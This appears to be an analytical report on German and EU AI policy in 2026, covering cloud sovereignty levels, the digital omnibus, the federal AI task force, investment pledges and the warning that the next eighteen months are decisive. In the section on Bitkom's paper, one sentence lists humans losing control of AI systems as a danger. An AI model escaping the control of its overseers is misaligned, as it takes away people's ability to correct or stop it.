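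Member states would have to assess the sovereignty risks of the cloud services behind critical public services, and buy according to four levels of sensitivity. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* describes this duty, and Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises what a provider would have to show at each level:

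| Level | What the provider must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | The infrastructure is in the EU |
| 2 | The service is independent of countries outside the EU |
| 3 | Ownership, control and staff meet EU criteria |
| 4 | The supply chain is fully transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU |

The Commission sensibly grades services by degree of sovereignty instead of dividing them into sovereign and non-sovereign. A US cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt should reach level 1 easily, but the CLOUD Act would make level 2 harder, and the company's American ownership would be an obstacle at level 3. SAP's subsidiary Delos, which is to run Microsoft services for German authorities, would have a better case at level 3 because its owner is German. At level 4, it would probably have to explain how it controls software that Microsoft writes.

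The effect of these rules depends on which level governments assign to their services. If ministries put nearly everything at level 1, US providers lose little. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can set the level for particular public activities through secondary legislation, which could later narrow governments' freedom to choose.

Public buyers would also have to consider "Union added value" alongside price when they buy cloud and AI services. It would be one criterion among several, so a non-European bidder could still win. Another principle, "open source first", worries software companies. In *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), the law firm Jones Day calls it a structural challenge to business models built on proprietary software. The warning is mainly for American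 providers, but SAP, Germany's strongest software company, also sells proprietary software and might not welcome this part of a law meant to help European suppliers.

The Act would not require most private companies to do anything. Operators that EU cybersecurity law classes as essential, such as those in energy or health care, could carry out the same risk assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make the assessments compulsory for some sectors.

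In *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, Markeviciute reports a divided response to the proposal. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* raises the practical objection that the act adds to an already complex patchwork of EU procurement rules. That is awkward for a German government that wants to simplify those rules and buy European technology faster.

The Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must both approve the text and can change it heavily. Until both approve it, no German authority has any duty under it.

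### The digital omnibus

The Commission proposed the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025, the day after the Berlin summit on digital sovereignty. An omnibus changes several existing laws at once. One half of this one covers data laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the other covers the AI Act.

#### Training on personal data

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. One is "legitimate interest", which applies if the company's interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Developers already rely on it for AI training, but they have to justify it case by case, and a court may disagree.

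The Commission wants the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people whose data they use, and protect those people's rights, including a right to object. The proposal would make some allowance for sensitive data, such as information on health or religion, that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could. In February 2026 Europe's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject this change to the definition.

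#### A later start for the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. "High-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, face the strictest duties short of a ban, including documentation, risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

The Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until the standards were ready, up to a final date. In May 2026 negotiators for the Council and the Parliament agreed on fixed dates instead: December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also took machinery largely out of the AI Act and left it to machinery safety law. At that point they had no comparable deal on the data protection half of the proposal.

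Germany pushed for much of this. At the Berlin summit, Merz and Macron had asked for a twelve-month delay, and Merz later took credit for the exemption for machinery. His 2025 coalition agreement had already committed the government to seek data protection exemptions in Brussels for small and medium-sized companies and for low-risk uses of data.

The delay gives limited help to Merz's plan to build models. A European frontier laboratory would train general-purpose models, and the omnibus leaves the AI Act's duties for developers of such models largely unchanged. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. Machine makers and companies that sell AI for hiring or lending gain more.

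#### Would lighter rules help European developers?

The government argues that European firms bear costs their competitors do not. A start-up with ten employees has to read the same law as Google, and it may give up on a product because of the legal risk. The Commission estimates that the omnibus would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Some independent evidence also suggests that the GDPR is expensive. The economist Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European and American firms and estimated that the regulation raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% on average. Two years after it took effect, they found, European firms stored roughly a quarter less data than they otherwise would have.

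Neither figure is strong evidence about AI models. The €5 billion covers paperwork across the whole economy. Demirer's study covers cloud use in the years around 2018, before anyone was training large language models commercially, and it does not include what people gain from data protection.

Critics such as noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, argue that the largest American firms would benefit most. They reason that permission to train on personal data is most useful to the companies that have the most of it, namely the owners of social networks, search engines and phone systems. Their best example is Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. A consumer group sought an injunction to stop it, but a court in Cologne refused.

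Meta gains more from a broad permission than European developers do, because none of them has a comparable store of posts. But Meta used its users' posts under the existing law, and it can pay lawyers to defend a disputed legal basis for years. A small European developer usually can't, so a clear rule might be worth more to it than to Meta.

The change to the GDPR might not do much for Germany, because the law does not cover much of the industrial data that German ministers and advisers keep naming as the country's main advantage in AI. The obstacles to collecting and using industrial data are more likely to be old machines that record nothing, incompatible formats and companies unwilling to share. German hospitals, insurers and banks could benefit more because they hold a lot of personal data.

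Nobody has measured how the gains would divide between European and foreign firms. The exemption for machinery helps German industry. The claim that looser data protection would produce better European models is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

### How far other capitals share the German aim

European countries broadly agree on building more computing capacity. The lists for the gigafactories include 18 countries, eight of which intend to contribute money but are not in line to host a site. The Netherlands and Austria are on neither list. France, the country that talks most about sovereignty, has joined the call for medium sites, which offers a smaller EU contribution per site. This does not show what French companies are building without EU help.

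European preference is much harder, and governments have argued about it in cloud policy for years. France's security label, SecNumCloud, caps the stake that non-EU owners can hold in a provider and requires protection against foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act. France tried to get similar conditions into an EU-wide certification scheme. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected because they feared higher prices and US retaliation, and a 2024 draft dropped the conditions.

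Germany was never firmly in either camp. C5, its catalogue of cloud security criteria, makes providers disclose which country's laws they are subject to, but doesn't exclude them for being American. This suits Germany, which exports a great deal to the United States and whose companies already rely on American cloud services. In the early 2026 debate on industrial policy, Merz wanted to limit European preference to strategic sectors and leave room for partner countries, while Macron wanted to apply it more widely.

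France and Germany differ less in practice than in speeches. The French company Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's cloud services from French data centres under French control. Delos has much the same arrangement in Germany. Both governments accept American software as long as a European company runs it. They moved closer still in June 2026 with their joint definition of digital sovereignty.

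The Cloud and AI Development Act reopens a dispute in the Council, because its levels 3 and 4 include ownership and control conditions like those France failed to get into the certification scheme. Countries that opposed those conditions before can argue for keeping most public services at the lower levels. Germany's vote will matter a lot, and Merz will have to decide how much preference for European companies he wants when that preference is legally binding and excludes American ones.

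## July to October 2026: the task force, the goal of third place and the investment pledges

At the start of July 2026 the Federal Chancellery set up the AI task force to draw up a complete list of what the German government's ministries were doing about AI. The government apparently had no such list, though it already had an AI strategy from 2018, a new roadmap with many dates and an expert report with 20 recommendations.

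### A task force of ministries

The Chancellery asked the task force to take stock of the government's current AI measures, and to make them fit together by October. It set out these tasks in a letter to the ministries' state secretaries, who rank directly below a minister. Politico obtained the letter, and Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* reports its contents. The first meeting was planned for the evening of 2 July in the Chancellery.

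Every federal ministry was to send one state secretary. The Digital Ministry led the work and coordinated five working groups, on frontier AI, AI safety, infrastructure, society and applications. The groups were to submit a short interim report by the end of August and their results by the end of September, so that the government would have a consistent position by the Digital Summit in November. The first agenda also covered foreign and security policy and the plans for an AI safety institute.

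Companies, researchers, campaign groups and the governments of the German states had no seat on the task force. There was some reason for this, since only the ministries could make commitments on their own behalf, and the economy ministry's commission had already collected plenty of outside advice in the spring. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie later criticised the result as the ministries talking to themselves.

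The bigger problem was probably that Wildberger's ministry could coordinate the other ministries but not overrule them or move their money. Under the German constitution, each minister runs their own department independently, within guidelines that the chancellor sets. The OECD had recommended coordination at the highest political level in 2024. The Chancellery convened the task force but gave the lead to Wildberger's ministry, which was itself one of the ministries that needed coordinating.

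On 3 July, a day after the planned first meeting, economy minister Katherina Reiche relaunched Platform Industry 4.0, a network of government, business and researchers, with a new focus on AI. She wanted AI applications to be standard in industry by 2030, according to *Reiche* (2026). The relaunch was the kind of separate initiative that the Chancellery was trying to bring together, although it did not conflict with the task force's work and her ministry may have planned it for months.

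### Why the Chancellery acted when it did

The Chancellery's letter gave "technological and geopolitical developments of the last weeks and months" as the reason for the task force. Several developments fit that description. In early April, Anthropic presented a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in all common operating systems and browsers. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026) reports that by 9 June, Germany's National Security Council had decided to create an institute to assess the most powerful AI models.

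A week or so later the US government issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off completely at short notice. *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), a July paper from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, mentions the episode. By November, Anthropic had a newer public version of Fable on the market.

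Until then, the risk of Washington cutting off a German company's access to AI had been mostly hypothetical. The Chancellery probably had the order in mind when it wrote to the state secretaries about two weeks later, though the passages Politico quoted do not mention it.

In early July, the government hoped that European AI models would become established in the long term and make Europe less dependent on the United States and China (*Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026)).

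### Bitkom's case for preparing for general AI

Bitkom's main subject was a larger one than export controls. It wanted the government to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that equals or surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. Bitkom considered it plausible, though not certain, that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. It relied on four kinds of evidence and was fairly open about their weaknesses:

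| Evidence | Finding | Weakness, according to Bitkom |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of several thousand AI researchers, published in early 2024 | 25% chance of AGI by the early 2030s, 50% by the 2040s | Progress had repeatedly surprised the respondents, and some answers were inconsistent |
| Heads of AI companies and leading scientists | Some find AGI very plausible within two to ten years | They may have an interest in saying so |
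| Metaculus, a forecasting website | Even odds by early 2033, as of July 2026 | Forecasters select themselves, and nobody has checked their knowledge of AI |
| Trends in computing, data and programming ability | The length of programming task that AI can finish alone has doubled about every three months since 2024 | Progress in algorithms is the hardest part to predict |

The four forecasts are less independent than they look in the table. Forecasters on Metaculus see the same trend lines as everyone else and listen to the heads of AI companies. The survey is the oldest of the four and gives the latest dates, so it may skew Bitkom's range late. Still, Bitkom only asked the government to plan for AGI as a serious possibility, which does not depend on the forecasts being right.

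Bitkom's six recommendations are weaker than the argument for them. It wanted much simpler rules for building AI data centres, better conditions for venture capital, easier access to training data, more AI spending and purchasing by the state, more AI specialists, and more AI expertise in government. As an association of technology companies, Bitkom would ask for most of this whether or not AGI was coming. It also listed dangers such as new weapons, mass manipulation and humans losing control of AI systems, but only the recommendation on government expertise comes close to addressing them.

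Bitkom called the task force a first step in the right direction and wanted it or a similar body to take up the large strategic questions about AGI next. Two of the five working groups, those on frontier AI and AI safety, would have been well suited to this.

### Neuhardenberg and "number three"

The cabinet met at Neuhardenberg Castle, east of Berlin, on 25 and 26 August. Much of the programme was about AI. Roland Busch, chief executive of Siemens, and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, gave the opening talks on competitiveness, sovereignty and key technologies. On the first day, Wildberger told the press that digital sovereignty includes having independent infrastructure and being competitive in AI. The Federal Chancellery's *Strengthening competitiveness and innovation* (2026) also lists demonstrations of an interceptor drone and of AI at the Federal Criminal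 Police Office.

Cohere builds its own general models and sells them to companies and governments that do not want to rely on the largest American providers. Gomez therefore had a commercial interest, but he also came from Canada, which Wildberger's ministry had named as a digital ally at the end of 2025.

The most quoted assessment of the retreat came from the news agency dts, which wrote on the first day that the government wanted to catch up considerably in AI but had "apparently given up" (*offenbar aufgegeben*) on a real top position. The claim about giving up is the agency's own reading, as "apparently" indicates. The headline of *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) gives the goal as becoming "number three". In its own account of the same meeting, the government set the more ambitious-sounding goal of returning Germany to the forefront, both technologically and economically.

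Third place could mean several things. The government may well have meant that Europe as a whole should come third in AI models, behind the United States and China, because dts followed the government's remark with a quotation about "the gap of the European models". That goal is not very demanding, since Europe arguably holds third place already. Third place for Germany alone would be very ambitious, because Germany would have to overtake France, which has Mistral, and several countries outside Europe.

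Third place could also still be far behind the United States and China. The aim the government published on 2 November, to narrow the gap with them by 2030, is better in this respect, though someone still has to decide how to measure the gap.

Merz was more specific about what Germany could leave to others. He called AI the "fourth industrial revolution", but said at the end of the retreat that Germany did not have to develop the most capable models everywhere, because specialised and practical solutions mattered more to many companies. Hesse (2026), in *KI-Offensive*, a report for the technology site mobiFlip, agreed that Germany need not win every global AI race. Merz's position was closer to the April advice of the economy ministry's commission than to the research ministry's promise, in its May roadmap, of a frontier model by 2030, though the word "everywhere" made his statement compatible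 with both.

#### Money and unfinished plans

Finance minister Lars Klingbeil promised that research and development money from the government's special fund would rise by 60% in 2027. The fund is €500 billion of borrowed money for infrastructure and climate protection, exempt from the normal limits on debt. The increase covers all research and development, not only AI. Hesse gives no starting amount, so it could be large or small in euros.

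Klingbeil also said that the government had set €50 billion of the €500 billion in motion after almost a year. The fund is meant to last twelve years, so an even pace would be about €42 billion a year. The government is slightly ahead of that, although the money set in motion has not necessarily been spent.

Company representatives at Neuhardenberg warned that Germany and Europe could fall behind in AI (Deutschlandfunk, *Wirtschaft warnt vor Rückständigkeit bei Künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2026). Spada (2026) asked in the taz newspaper article *Deutschland künstlich intelligent* whether the cabinet was right to place so much hope in the technology. Ralf Wintergerst, president of the association Bitkom, said that Germany had to develop, test and apply AI itself. He thought that the proposals had been made long ago and that the government now had to carry them out. By Bitkom's count, the government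 had completed only 12% of its plans for digital policy (Bitkom 2026).

Six weeks later the figure had reached 14%, according to Bitkom's *Digitalpolitik* (2026), which puts the share of plans under way at 59%. The count gives a small change to a form the same weight as a national data centre strategy, so the percentage is a rough guide at best. But it supports Wintergerst's complaint that the government was better at starting things than finishing them.

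#### No slowdown for Europe

In September, leading American AI companies called for slower AI research and development for safety reasons. The German government was sceptical and opposed a slowdown in Europe (*Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026)). This was predictable for a country trying to catch up, because followers stay behind if everyone slows down by the same amount but gain ground if only the leaders do. However, Europe's lag is not a reason to dismiss the companies' safety concerns.

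Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary at the Digital Ministry, warned around the same time that Europe was focusing too much on regulation and might end up a spectator. He wanted companies to invest more in AI data centres (Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026)).

### How far behind European developers are

By late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind. No European developer led in either group.

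Mistral comes closest. It trains its own general models and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which German politicians once treated as the country's answer to OpenAI, stopped competing on large general models in 2024 and turned to software that helps companies and public offices run AI. As of October, a German-led project called SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) was due to publish an open-source model soon.

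Bitkom's figure for programming tasks gives some idea of how much a delay matters. It comes from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long a task would take a professional programmer, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every three months, a developer six months behind the leaders has a model that manages tasks a quarter as long as theirs can. A developer one year behind has a model that manages tasks a sixteenth as long, so when the best model can do a 40-hour task, the follower's can do one of two and a half hours.

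This is only an illustration, since it covers just programming and assumes that the followers move along the same path as the leaders. But it shows why holding third place might not be worth much. A European laboratory could stay exactly one year behind the leaders and keep its rank while the gap in the work their models can do kept growing.

How much this matters depends on what the AI is used for. Last year's model may be good enough for a company that uses AI to answer questions about its pumps, but a bank defending its network against attackers who have the newest models needs a more recent one. Merz's remark at Neuhardenberg fits the company's case much better than the bank's.

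Björn Ommer, who leads a computer vision group at the University of Munich, thinks Europe should choose carefully which kinds of AI to pursue. He points out that frontier language models require far more resources than models for images and other kinds of data, and that much of the cost comes after training, in running the models and making them secure. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) contains his advice, along with other expert comments that Science Media Center Germany collected for journalists. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, whose founders came out of Ommer's research group, lends his view some support because its image generators compete internationally.

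Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, also advised against training ever larger language models. He preferred efficient models and applications in industry and robotics, where German companies have data and experience. He thought Germany's lack of capital and entrepreneurship was a bigger problem than computing capacity, which Merz had emphasized in June. He suggested letting insurers invest more in venture capital.

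Wildberger remained optimistic and said at the end of November that Germany and Europe could still catch up with the United States and China in AI (*Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026)).

### The October summit and the €225 billion

On 19 October the government held an investment summit in Berlin and announced a partnership with Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended. An investment reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros is to bring Nvidia chips to Germany, but it is unclear who will make it. Companies such as Siemens and Deutsche Telekom are to take part, and the chips are expected to be used to train models and in industry and robotics.

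The sum is modest, similar to Telekom's spending on its Munich expansion alone. Glauner said hundreds of millions would not be enough.

The government stressed the deal's importance for German sovereignty. Glauner and Ommer both thought the deal sensible, since Germany can't currently do without Nvidia, but neither accepted the government's claim about sovereignty. Glauner warned against confusing such a partnership with technological sovereignty, but he liked the plan to let companies adapt the models, run them themselves and keep control of their data. Ommer called the deal a bridge that must not become the final stop, and wanted Germany to look for other chip suppliers in the meantime. On the definition used here, they are right, because the deal gives German companies more control over models and data but not over chips.

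Amazon, Nvidia and other companies pledged a much larger sum at the summit, more than €225 billion by the economy ministry's count. Stanciuc doesn't report what period this total covers, how it breaks down or how much of it is new money, so it is hard to say what the pledges are worth.

Investment totals like the ministry's often include investments that companies had already decided on. In July 2025, 61 companies promised Merz that they would invest €631 billion by 2028 in a campaign called "Made for Germany", and that sum included existing plans. The ministry's new total could count some of the same projects again.

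How €225 billion compares with American companies' annual spending depends on the period it covers. It is €45 billion a year over five years, or €22.5 billion a year over ten. Data centre pledges can run for many years. In 2024, Amazon promised €7.8 billion through 2040 for its "sovereign" European cloud in Brandenburg, which is less than half a billion a year.

It is unclear how much of the €225 billion is for AI. The Nvidia deal, worth "hundreds of millions" of euros, is less than half a percent of the total. Bitkom cites studies by the think tank KIRA and the consulting firm Deloitte that found a shortfall in the mid double-digit billions of euros for the AI computing Germany will need by 2028 or 2030, not counting the training of frontier models. The pledges could roughly close that gap if a quarter of the money, about €56 billion, went into AI data centres in that time, but not if most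 of it is for factories, warehouses and offices.

An Amazon data centre in Germany would count towards the government's target of quadrupling computing capacity, but Amazon would control it. The government could therefore reach the target largely with pledges like Amazon's and remain about as dependent as before.

### Merz in Asia

Before the Digital Summit, Merz spent five days in Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Stanciuc mentions no AI agreement from the trip, and Merz included none of the three countries when he later named like-minded partners.

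The choice of countries makes sense, at least for chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Japanese companies supply many of the machines and chemicals for chip production. Closer ties with both countries might help Germany with other parts of the supply chain, but it would still depend on Nvidia.

South Korea is also competing with Germany for third place, behind the United States and China. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, wants to make it one of the world's top three AI powers.

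## 2 November 2026: the warning that eighteen months will decide

The AI task force's report says that Germany has a strong starting position, especially in research, but could fall steadily further behind the United States and China. The ministries write that "the window for reducing this gap will soon close" and that the next twelve to eighteen months are therefore decisive for setting the course. Politico first reported the passage, and the news agency dpa quotes it from its own copy of the report.

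*Weichenstellung* is a railway word for setting the points that send a train down one track or another. In politics it means decisions that are hard to reverse. So the ministries were saying that Germany must take the important decisions by a certain date, not that it would have caught up or lost by then. Counting from 2 November 2026, the period ends between early November 2027 and early May 2028.

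Much of the coverage lost this distinction. dpa's opening sentence says the next year and a half will decide whether Germany keeps up at all. The headline of *Nächste 12 Monate entscheidend* (2026) mentions only the 12 months, and Leisegang writes of 18 months at most. On 30 November, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU-KI-Gesandter* (2026), the EU's AI envoy gave Europe the same 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, which is far harder than setting a course.

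The warning comes from the government itself. Markus Richter, a state secretary at the Digital Ministry, led the task force, and in October the ministries turned its results into a joint report. The IT blogger Christian Grams, who read all 39 pages for Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), noticed that the ministries had also drafted messages for the summit based on the report. This is common practice, but a short deadline makes a good message, which is one reason not to read the eighteen-month figure as a forecast.

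### What the ministries think is wrong

The task force calls AI the defining general-purpose technology of the 21st century. It expects AI to revive weak growth, help an ageing society work more efficiently and make up for a shortage of skilled workers. It says Germany's main problem is that the country turns research and industrial strength into commercial applications too slowly. The OECD had said much the same in 2024, and Merz in 2025.

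The ministries openly acknowledge the size of the gap. From their figures, Grams calculates that private investors put about 73 times as much into AI in the United States in 2025 as in Germany. The ministries also concede that they had lacked a common understanding of "AI nation", a term the coalition agreement had already used. Grams points out that the government needed a year and a half in office to define its own goal, as long as it now gives the whole country to set its course.

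### From spending to dependence

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie summarises the argument in the report's introduction. The argument begins with the claim that the United States and China are mobilising far more money for computing infrastructure than the EU's entire annual budget. This is the best-supported part. The EU budget is a little under €200 billion a year, and the largest American cloud companies together spend more than that. China's contribution is smaller. Its planned state funding for a national network of AI data centres is about $295 billion over five years, or $59 billion a year. The EU budget is a slightly odd yardstick, because most of it goes to farming and poorer regions. European companies' investment in computing would be a better one.

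The ministries believe that AI is developing faster than the state, citizens and most companies can cope with. Whether they can cope is a judgement, but there is good evidence that AI is developing quickly. If the trend in programming tasks that Bitkom cited in July continues, in eighteen months AI will be able to finish tasks 64 times as long as those it can finish now.

The last part of the warning is that whoever fails to build the technology, talent, infrastructure and applications in time will depend on other people's decisions in the long run. The Zentrum's summary calls this *Fremdbestimmung*, or control from outside. The US export order on Anthropic's models in June is strong evidence that this can happen, but it doesn't show how much time is left.

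The argument also depends on the premise that suppliers, customers and technical standards settle early and are hard to change afterwards. If that were false, Germany could wait until 2029 and buy better chips for less money. The ministries largely assume both this premise and the figure of twelve to eighteen months, rather than supporting them with evidence.

### Reasons to take the deadline seriously

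The figure makes more sense counted back from 2030. By then the government wants four times the AI data centre capacity of 2025, with each data centre taking at most two and a half years from application to operation. A developer whose site takes that long must apply by the end of June 2028 to open it by the end of 2030. If projects take a little longer, say 32 to 38 months, the application deadline falls almost exactly in the task force's window.

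It is unclear whether the ministries calculated it this way, and the match may be a coincidence. But this calculation does explain how eighteen months could be decisive when hardly anything large can be built in that time. Under the government's own target, a data centre whose operator applied on the day of the summit would open in May 2029, a year after the window closes. For some sites the date has probably passed already, because getting a large grid connection can take longer than constructing the building. Operators around Frankfurt, Germany's biggest data centre location, have to wait many years for one.

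Another reason to hurry is that many companies will choose their first serious AI supplier in the next few years, since the government wants 55% of small and medium-sized companies to use AI by 2030. Switching suppliers gets more expensive the longer a company waits, because its staff learn one set of tools, its programmers connect those tools to its other software, and it has to test everything again before a switch.

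Early choices tie companies to their cloud services and office software, but perhaps less to AI models, where Germany is furthest behind. A program that sends text to one model and gets text back can often use another with modest changes, and many companies already use several models. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act is also due to stop cloud providers from charging customers to switch.

The most serious argument for urgency is that AI developers now use their own models to speed up their research. If a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, a lead grows by itself, and a country that starts two years late may end up much more than two years behind. Nobody knows how strong this effect will be. If it is strong, Germany and Europe may have less than eighteen months, and data centres that open in 2030 would come very late.

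### Reasons for doubt

The calculation from data centre lead times works only because the government chose 2030. Had it chosen 2032, the same reasoning would give Germany until 2030 to decide. No change in the technology is tied to 2030. The Zentrum notes that the date falls a year after the current parliamentary term ends.

Others who share the worry give different dates, or none. Bitkom's range for the arrival of general AI spans at least a decade. In September 2025 ATHENE thought that Germany could still become one of the leading AI nations by 2030 with a lot of money and the right strategy. The *KI-Agenda* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2026), a discussion draft from Austria's chancellery dated 19 November, opens with a "tipping point" and warns of new dependencies in terms very close to the German ones, but its opening gives no deadline in months.

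#### Deadlines that passed

Germany and the EU have missed many digital deadlines. A 2017 German law required public authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022, but most did not. Grams also mentions the copper telephone network, which still has no switch-off date. In 2000, EU leaders promised to make Europe the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010.

These cases are better evidence against the plan than against the warning. They suggest that the government will probably not do in eighteen months what it says it must. They don't show whether missing the date will matter, but what followed the promise of 2000 is not very reassuring. Over the next ten years, American companies built the leading search engine, social network and smartphone systems, and Europe has not caught up in any of them.

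#### Latecomers that caught up

Latecomers did catch up in other industries. Samsung began making memory chips in 1983, long after American and Japanese companies, and led the world market about ten years later. Airbus, founded in 1970 and supported by European governments for decades, first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. In both industries, buyers could compare products and change suppliers for their next order. Search engines and social networks are different because each new user makes the leader's service better or more attractive.

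AI models have so far looked more like memory chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and came close to the best American models by early 2025, despite US limits on chip exports. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that catching up will be impossible after 2028. But DeepSeek could draw on many Chinese engineers and a rich parent company, and it caught up before AI was doing much of the research. Latecomers also needed patience and money. Neither Samsung nor Airbus overtook the leaders in eighteen months, which rather supports the view that Germany should start early.

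#### No test for having missed it

The ministries have not said how anyone could tell that the window had closed, and their targets are for 2030. Germany's results would not show whether the deadline was real, because the government could attribute success to having acted in time, and a later government could blame failure on its predecessor's slowness.

The deadline also seems to move. The EU's envoy gave the same twelve to eighteen months four weeks after the task force did, so the European deadline falls four weeks after the German one. If politicians are still giving Europe twelve to eighteen months in the autumn of 2027, readers can safely ignore the number.

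According to Grams, the ministries state on page 10 that the targets and measures imply no funding decisions and do not bind the federal states or local authorities. This suggests that the government was not sure of its own eighteen-month warning, since a government that was sure would normally set aside money first. The Zentrum finds that the measures hardly match the problem described, since the government had planned many of them anyway.

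### netzpolitik.org's objection and the government's position

Leisegang writes that there are "supposedly" (*angeblich*) at most 18 months left, but he doesn't give his own estimate or argue that Germany has more time. He objects mainly to how the hurry affects the debate. Merz had spoken of an epochal shift of power and resources, and Leisegang thinks the summit should have discussed how politics could shape it. Instead, in his view, the government pushed economic growth and looser data rules, with little civil society present to object.

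This is a fair criticism of the summit, but it does not show that the task force is wrong, because a deadline can be convenient for the people who announce it and still be correct. A convenient deadline does need stronger evidence, since a short one makes it easier to put off questions about jobs, data protection or the environment.

The government does not appear to have replied to Leisegang directly. Wildberger addressed doubters in general at the summit, dividing the debate into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No". According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, Team Yes believes that Germany will keep its prosperity, sovereignty and democracy only if it masters the technology itself, so it must accelerate now to be able to deal with everything else later. Team Yes thus takes the deadline for granted. The division also leaves no obvious place for people who want Germany to build its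 own AI but doubt that the next eighteen months will be decisive.

Merz himself sounded calmer on the same day. Kerl reports that Merz saw no reason to put speed above everything else, even though AI often develops faster than politicians can act. This can fit with the task force's report if he was talking about values and not data centres. Still, one might expect a chancellor who believed that a year and a half would decide the matter to sound more urgent.

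### What to check in spring 2028

The task force is to meet at least once a quarter from now on, with monitoring of its progress, as Hesse reports. By early May 2028 it should therefore have met about six times. If it publishes the results, checking will be easy. Otherwise, most of the following should be possible to find out from public sources:

| What to look up | A sign that Germany set its course in time |
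|---|---|
| Applications for data centres and grid connections | Enough to reach four times the 2025 capacity by the end of 2030 |
| AI gigafactory | A German consortium has signed a contract and is building |
| Federal budgets for 2027 and 2028 | New money for the plan's measures |
| The best European general model | Fewer months behind the best American one than in November 2026 |
| AI use in small and medium-sized companies | More than a third of the way from the 2026 level to 55% |
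| AI contracts of federal authorities | The authority can change supplier without rebuilding its applications |

The "third" is the share of time that will have passed, 18 of the 50 months between the summit and the end of 2030. New technologies often spread slowly at first, so a slightly lower figure would not be alarming. The targets can change, so it is best to use those in place on 2 November 2026. In May the government wanted four times as many AI start-ups by 2030, and in November three times as many.

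The next federal election is due in early 2029, so voters will be able to judge the eighteen months but not the 2030 goal. They can use the table only to check whether the government kept to its timetable. It will take longer to find out whether the eighteen-month window existed. The task force will have been wrong about the deadline if Germany fails on most of these points and European developers still narrow the gap by 2030. If Germany succeeds on nearly all of them and the gap still grows, the deadline was probably too late or the plan too small.

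## 2 November 2026: Merz's argument for building AI at home

On the day the task force published its deadline, Merz told the Digital Summit why he thinks Germany needs its own AI in the first place. His argument has five steps:

1. AI is "automated problem-solving competence" and will enter every field.
2. Countries that do not control it will rely on countries that do.
3. Relying on others for it costs a country freedom of action.
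4. Only leaders can be sovereign.
5. Germany and Europe must therefore be able to develop and run AI along the whole supply chain, and they must move faster.

Merz asked who will be able to shape the technological foundations of their own freedom. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, which criticises much of the speech, thinks he was right to ask.

The weak point in Merz's argument is the claim that only those who lead in AI can be sovereign. Without that claim, the argument still gives good reasons to keep alternatives to American suppliers, but doing so costs much less than trying to lead.

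Merz also set two different standards for success. He said Germany must avoid becoming *entirely* dependent on others, which a country can do by keeping a second supplier for whatever matters most. But he also said the eventual goal was to produce and run the technology independently, from hardware to software, according to *مستشار ألمانيا* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters report in the Egyptian newspaper Veto. He had asked for less in September 2025, when Murray quoted him as wanting Europe to "develop some of our strengths ourselves". His call for speed has changed less. In November 2025, Rinke and Murray reported for Reuters that he already wanted swift digital action because of "tectonic shifts" in political and economic power.

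### Renting competence

According to Euronews, Merz said he would like to understand AI as automated problem-solving competence. That definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator. Leisegang quotes Merz calling AI a general-purpose technology that can increasingly solve problems by itself at every level of value creation, in every field of research and in all areas of society. Leisegang considers this a naive faith in technology and points out that language models invent facts, make errors and have biases.

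AI's errors are a good reason for a hospital or a court to introduce it carefully, but they barely weaken Merz's argument. Companies already rely on software and people that make mistakes, and the models are improving quickly. A better objection is that many public problems do not come from a lack of competence. German engineers know how to build flats and railway lines. Construction takes so long partly because people disagree about where to build and who should pay, and a model cannot settle those disagreements. Still, Merz's argument depends only on AI becoming important in most industries, which is very likely.

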